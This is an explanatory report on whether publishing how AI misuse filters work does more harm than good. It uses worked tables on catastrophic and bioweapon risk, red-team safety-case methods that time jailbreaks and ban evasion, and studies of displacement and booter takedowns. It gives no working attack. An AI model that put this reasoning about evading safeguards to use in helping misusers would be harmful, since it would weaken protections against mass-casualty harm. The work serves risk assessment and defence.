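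A company doesn't need to know m and r to calculate when a mechanism disclosure would have prevented as much harm as it caused. Displacement reduces the initial harm and the later benefit by the same proportion, so the answer stays at two months unless displacement is complete. The company mainly needs the success rates before, during and after the exposed period, which its testers can estimate. A policy disclosure is harder to judge because its effect depends on where the deterred people go.

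### One success in the exposed month

The calculation so far assumes that less harm in later months can make up for more harm now. This is reasonable for spam and small frauds, but less so for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

Suppose misuse of the model could also cause a catastrophe as bad as 100 million ordinary successes. The filter already works well against this kind of misuse, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a month. The mechanism disclosure raises it to 1 in 10,000 for one month, and the repair then cuts it to half its original level.

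| | Ordinary harm | Chance of a catastrophe that month | Expected harm from a catastrophe | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 181 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,181 |
| Exposed month | 272 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,272 |
| After the repair | 135.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 500 | 635.5 |

The exposed month now adds 9,091 units of harm, and the repair prevents 545.5 a month, so the repair takes about 17 months to offset the exposed month, instead of two. By then the company may well have replaced the model. Recovery takes longer because a good filter leaves little risk for a repair to remove. Even a perfect repair could lower the chance of harm by only 1 in 100,000 a month, while a disclosure can raise it many times over.

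The company would learn very little about this risk from experience. In 9,999 out of 10,000 such months there would be no catastrophe, and the company might conclude that the disclosure had been safe. If the catastrophe did happen, the ordinary savings of 45.5 units a month would take about 180,000 years to offset it.

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

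Together, these protections remove 0.85 percentage points of annual risk, which is at least 850 expected deaths a year. A disclosure that undid a tenth of that protection for one month would cause about seven expected deaths. This figure is rough because the experts' answer doesn't separate the effect of filters from that of screening. Most of the experts also thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

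Risk may also rise more slowly than the help that gets through. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold AI boost to novices' laboratory skills with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse risk should be based on expected harm, but finds too little evidence on biology to set a numerical limit.

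### What published safety cases count

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of helping with serious harm, in which case revealing how the filter works would add very little risk. Otherwise, it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

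Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical developer's argument that its safeguards protect against misuse. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. When a tester does something that would get an account banned, the developer adds time to the tester's total instead of closing the account. Other testers measure how long it takes to get round a ban.

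The developer then adds this evasion time to the time a novice would need with an unfiltered model and estimates how many novices would persist that long. In the simplified example below, 100 novices start a harmful project each year, and those who finish have a 10% chance of success.

| | Days needed | Novices who persist | Successes a year | Successes the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | – |
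| Assistant with filters | 50 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Assistant with filters, after a mechanism disclosure | 30 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Assistant without filters | 20 | 60 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

In this approach, disclosing how the filters work does harm by reducing the time it takes to evade them, in this example from 30 days to 10. This is more realistic than using a single success rate because it accounts for people who would succeed if they kept trying but give up first.

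Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that novices would do without the assistant, which accounts for the tools people already have. But they assume that a blocked novice keeps trying to get past the same filters rather than switching to another company's model. They also hold the number of attempts fixed, so a policy page that deterred 200 people would not change their result. They count a ban only as lost time, which leaves out anyone who gives up for fear of the police.

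Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can correct a dangerous weakness within one month, a figure they call arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because a novice's project is slow, so a one-month response is fast enough. This is somewhat reassuring about disclosure, since a person who needs six months of help can't finish in the month before the weakness is corrected, although they keep any answers they have already obtained. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach works poorly if a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

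They also advise developers to give testers at least as much information about the safeguards as misusers will have, including any description the developer plans to publish. A company that followed this advice could show testers the draft description to estimate how much harm publishing it would do.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of attackers to vary. It models nine kinds of cyberattack using that number, how many attempts each attacker makes, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for one kind of attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success.

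This suggests that the effect of a policy disclosure is hard to predict, because it works mainly by changing how many people try. The effect of a mechanism disclosure on the chance of success may be easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

### Studies that could supply the numbers

Expert estimates can substitute for missing measurements. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), measurements are scarce partly because companies develop and release models so quickly that it is hard to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work.

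One way to measure the effect of a disclosure is to introduce it in some regions or products before others. British police did something similar with booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. From December 2017 to June 2018, they paid for Google adverts that told people in the UK searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. In their study of booter takedowns, Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared shortly after the adverts ended.

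The main source of bias in such a comparison is movement between the groups. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 misuse attempts a month, and a warning in one of them prevents 100 attempts and shifts another 100 to the other region. The company sees 800 attempts in the region with the warning and 1,100 in the other, so it may conclude that the warning prevented 300 attempts when the actual number was 100. A third region that misusers can't easily reach would help reveal the error, as the comparison area does in the weighted displacement quotient.

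Online, most regions are easy to reach from elsewhere. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found a significant increase in the use of tools to bypass the block. An Italian who used a VPN to connect through Austria would have been counted as an Austrian user, in a group the block wasn't supposed to affect. Staggering disclosure by region works better for warnings and event notices, which a company can show in only one country, than for a technical document that anyone can read once it is online.

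Researchers can also compare what people say on criminal forums before and after an announcement. The main problem is that other things change at the same time. The largest booter takedown took place in mid-December 2022, and the number of attacks often drops around Christmas. Two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used also showed a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 20 to 40% drop after the takedown as an upper limit on its effect. Forum posts about the British police increased, but largely because the police were posting there themselves.

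AI companies often announce new safeguards when they release a model, which makes the effect of the announcement almost impossible to separate from the effects of the model and its filter. A company could avoid this by announcing safeguards on a randomly chosen date, some weeks away from any release.

Records of what people do are more informative than forum posts. Police redirected visitors from the seized booter sites to a page that the researchers ran, which recorded 653,107 internet addresses. About 25% of these addresses were used to visit more than one seized site. This gives a rough estimate of m for booters, but it is probably too low because it leaves out people who moved to a booter that was still running.

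AI companies could measure m directly by pooling their data on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have used their information-sharing agreement and that the forum plans to try sharing with other companies. To measure displacement, companies would also need to share how many people they blocked and how many of those people were later found elsewhere.

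The results would still be biased, because they would count only the misusers whom participating companies catch. Suppose 30 of every 100 blocked people move, 20 of them to open-weight models or companies outside the scheme. If the participating companies recognise only half of the other 10, they will estimate m at 5% instead of 30%. In the worked example, they would then estimate the harm done elsewhere at 13.5 units instead of 81, and overestimate how much harm their filters prevent.

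Pooling data would also put honest users at risk. Most requests that a filter blocks may be harmless, so a shared list of blocked users could be mostly innocent people. An independent body could reduce this risk by matching encrypted account details and giving the companies only the totals.
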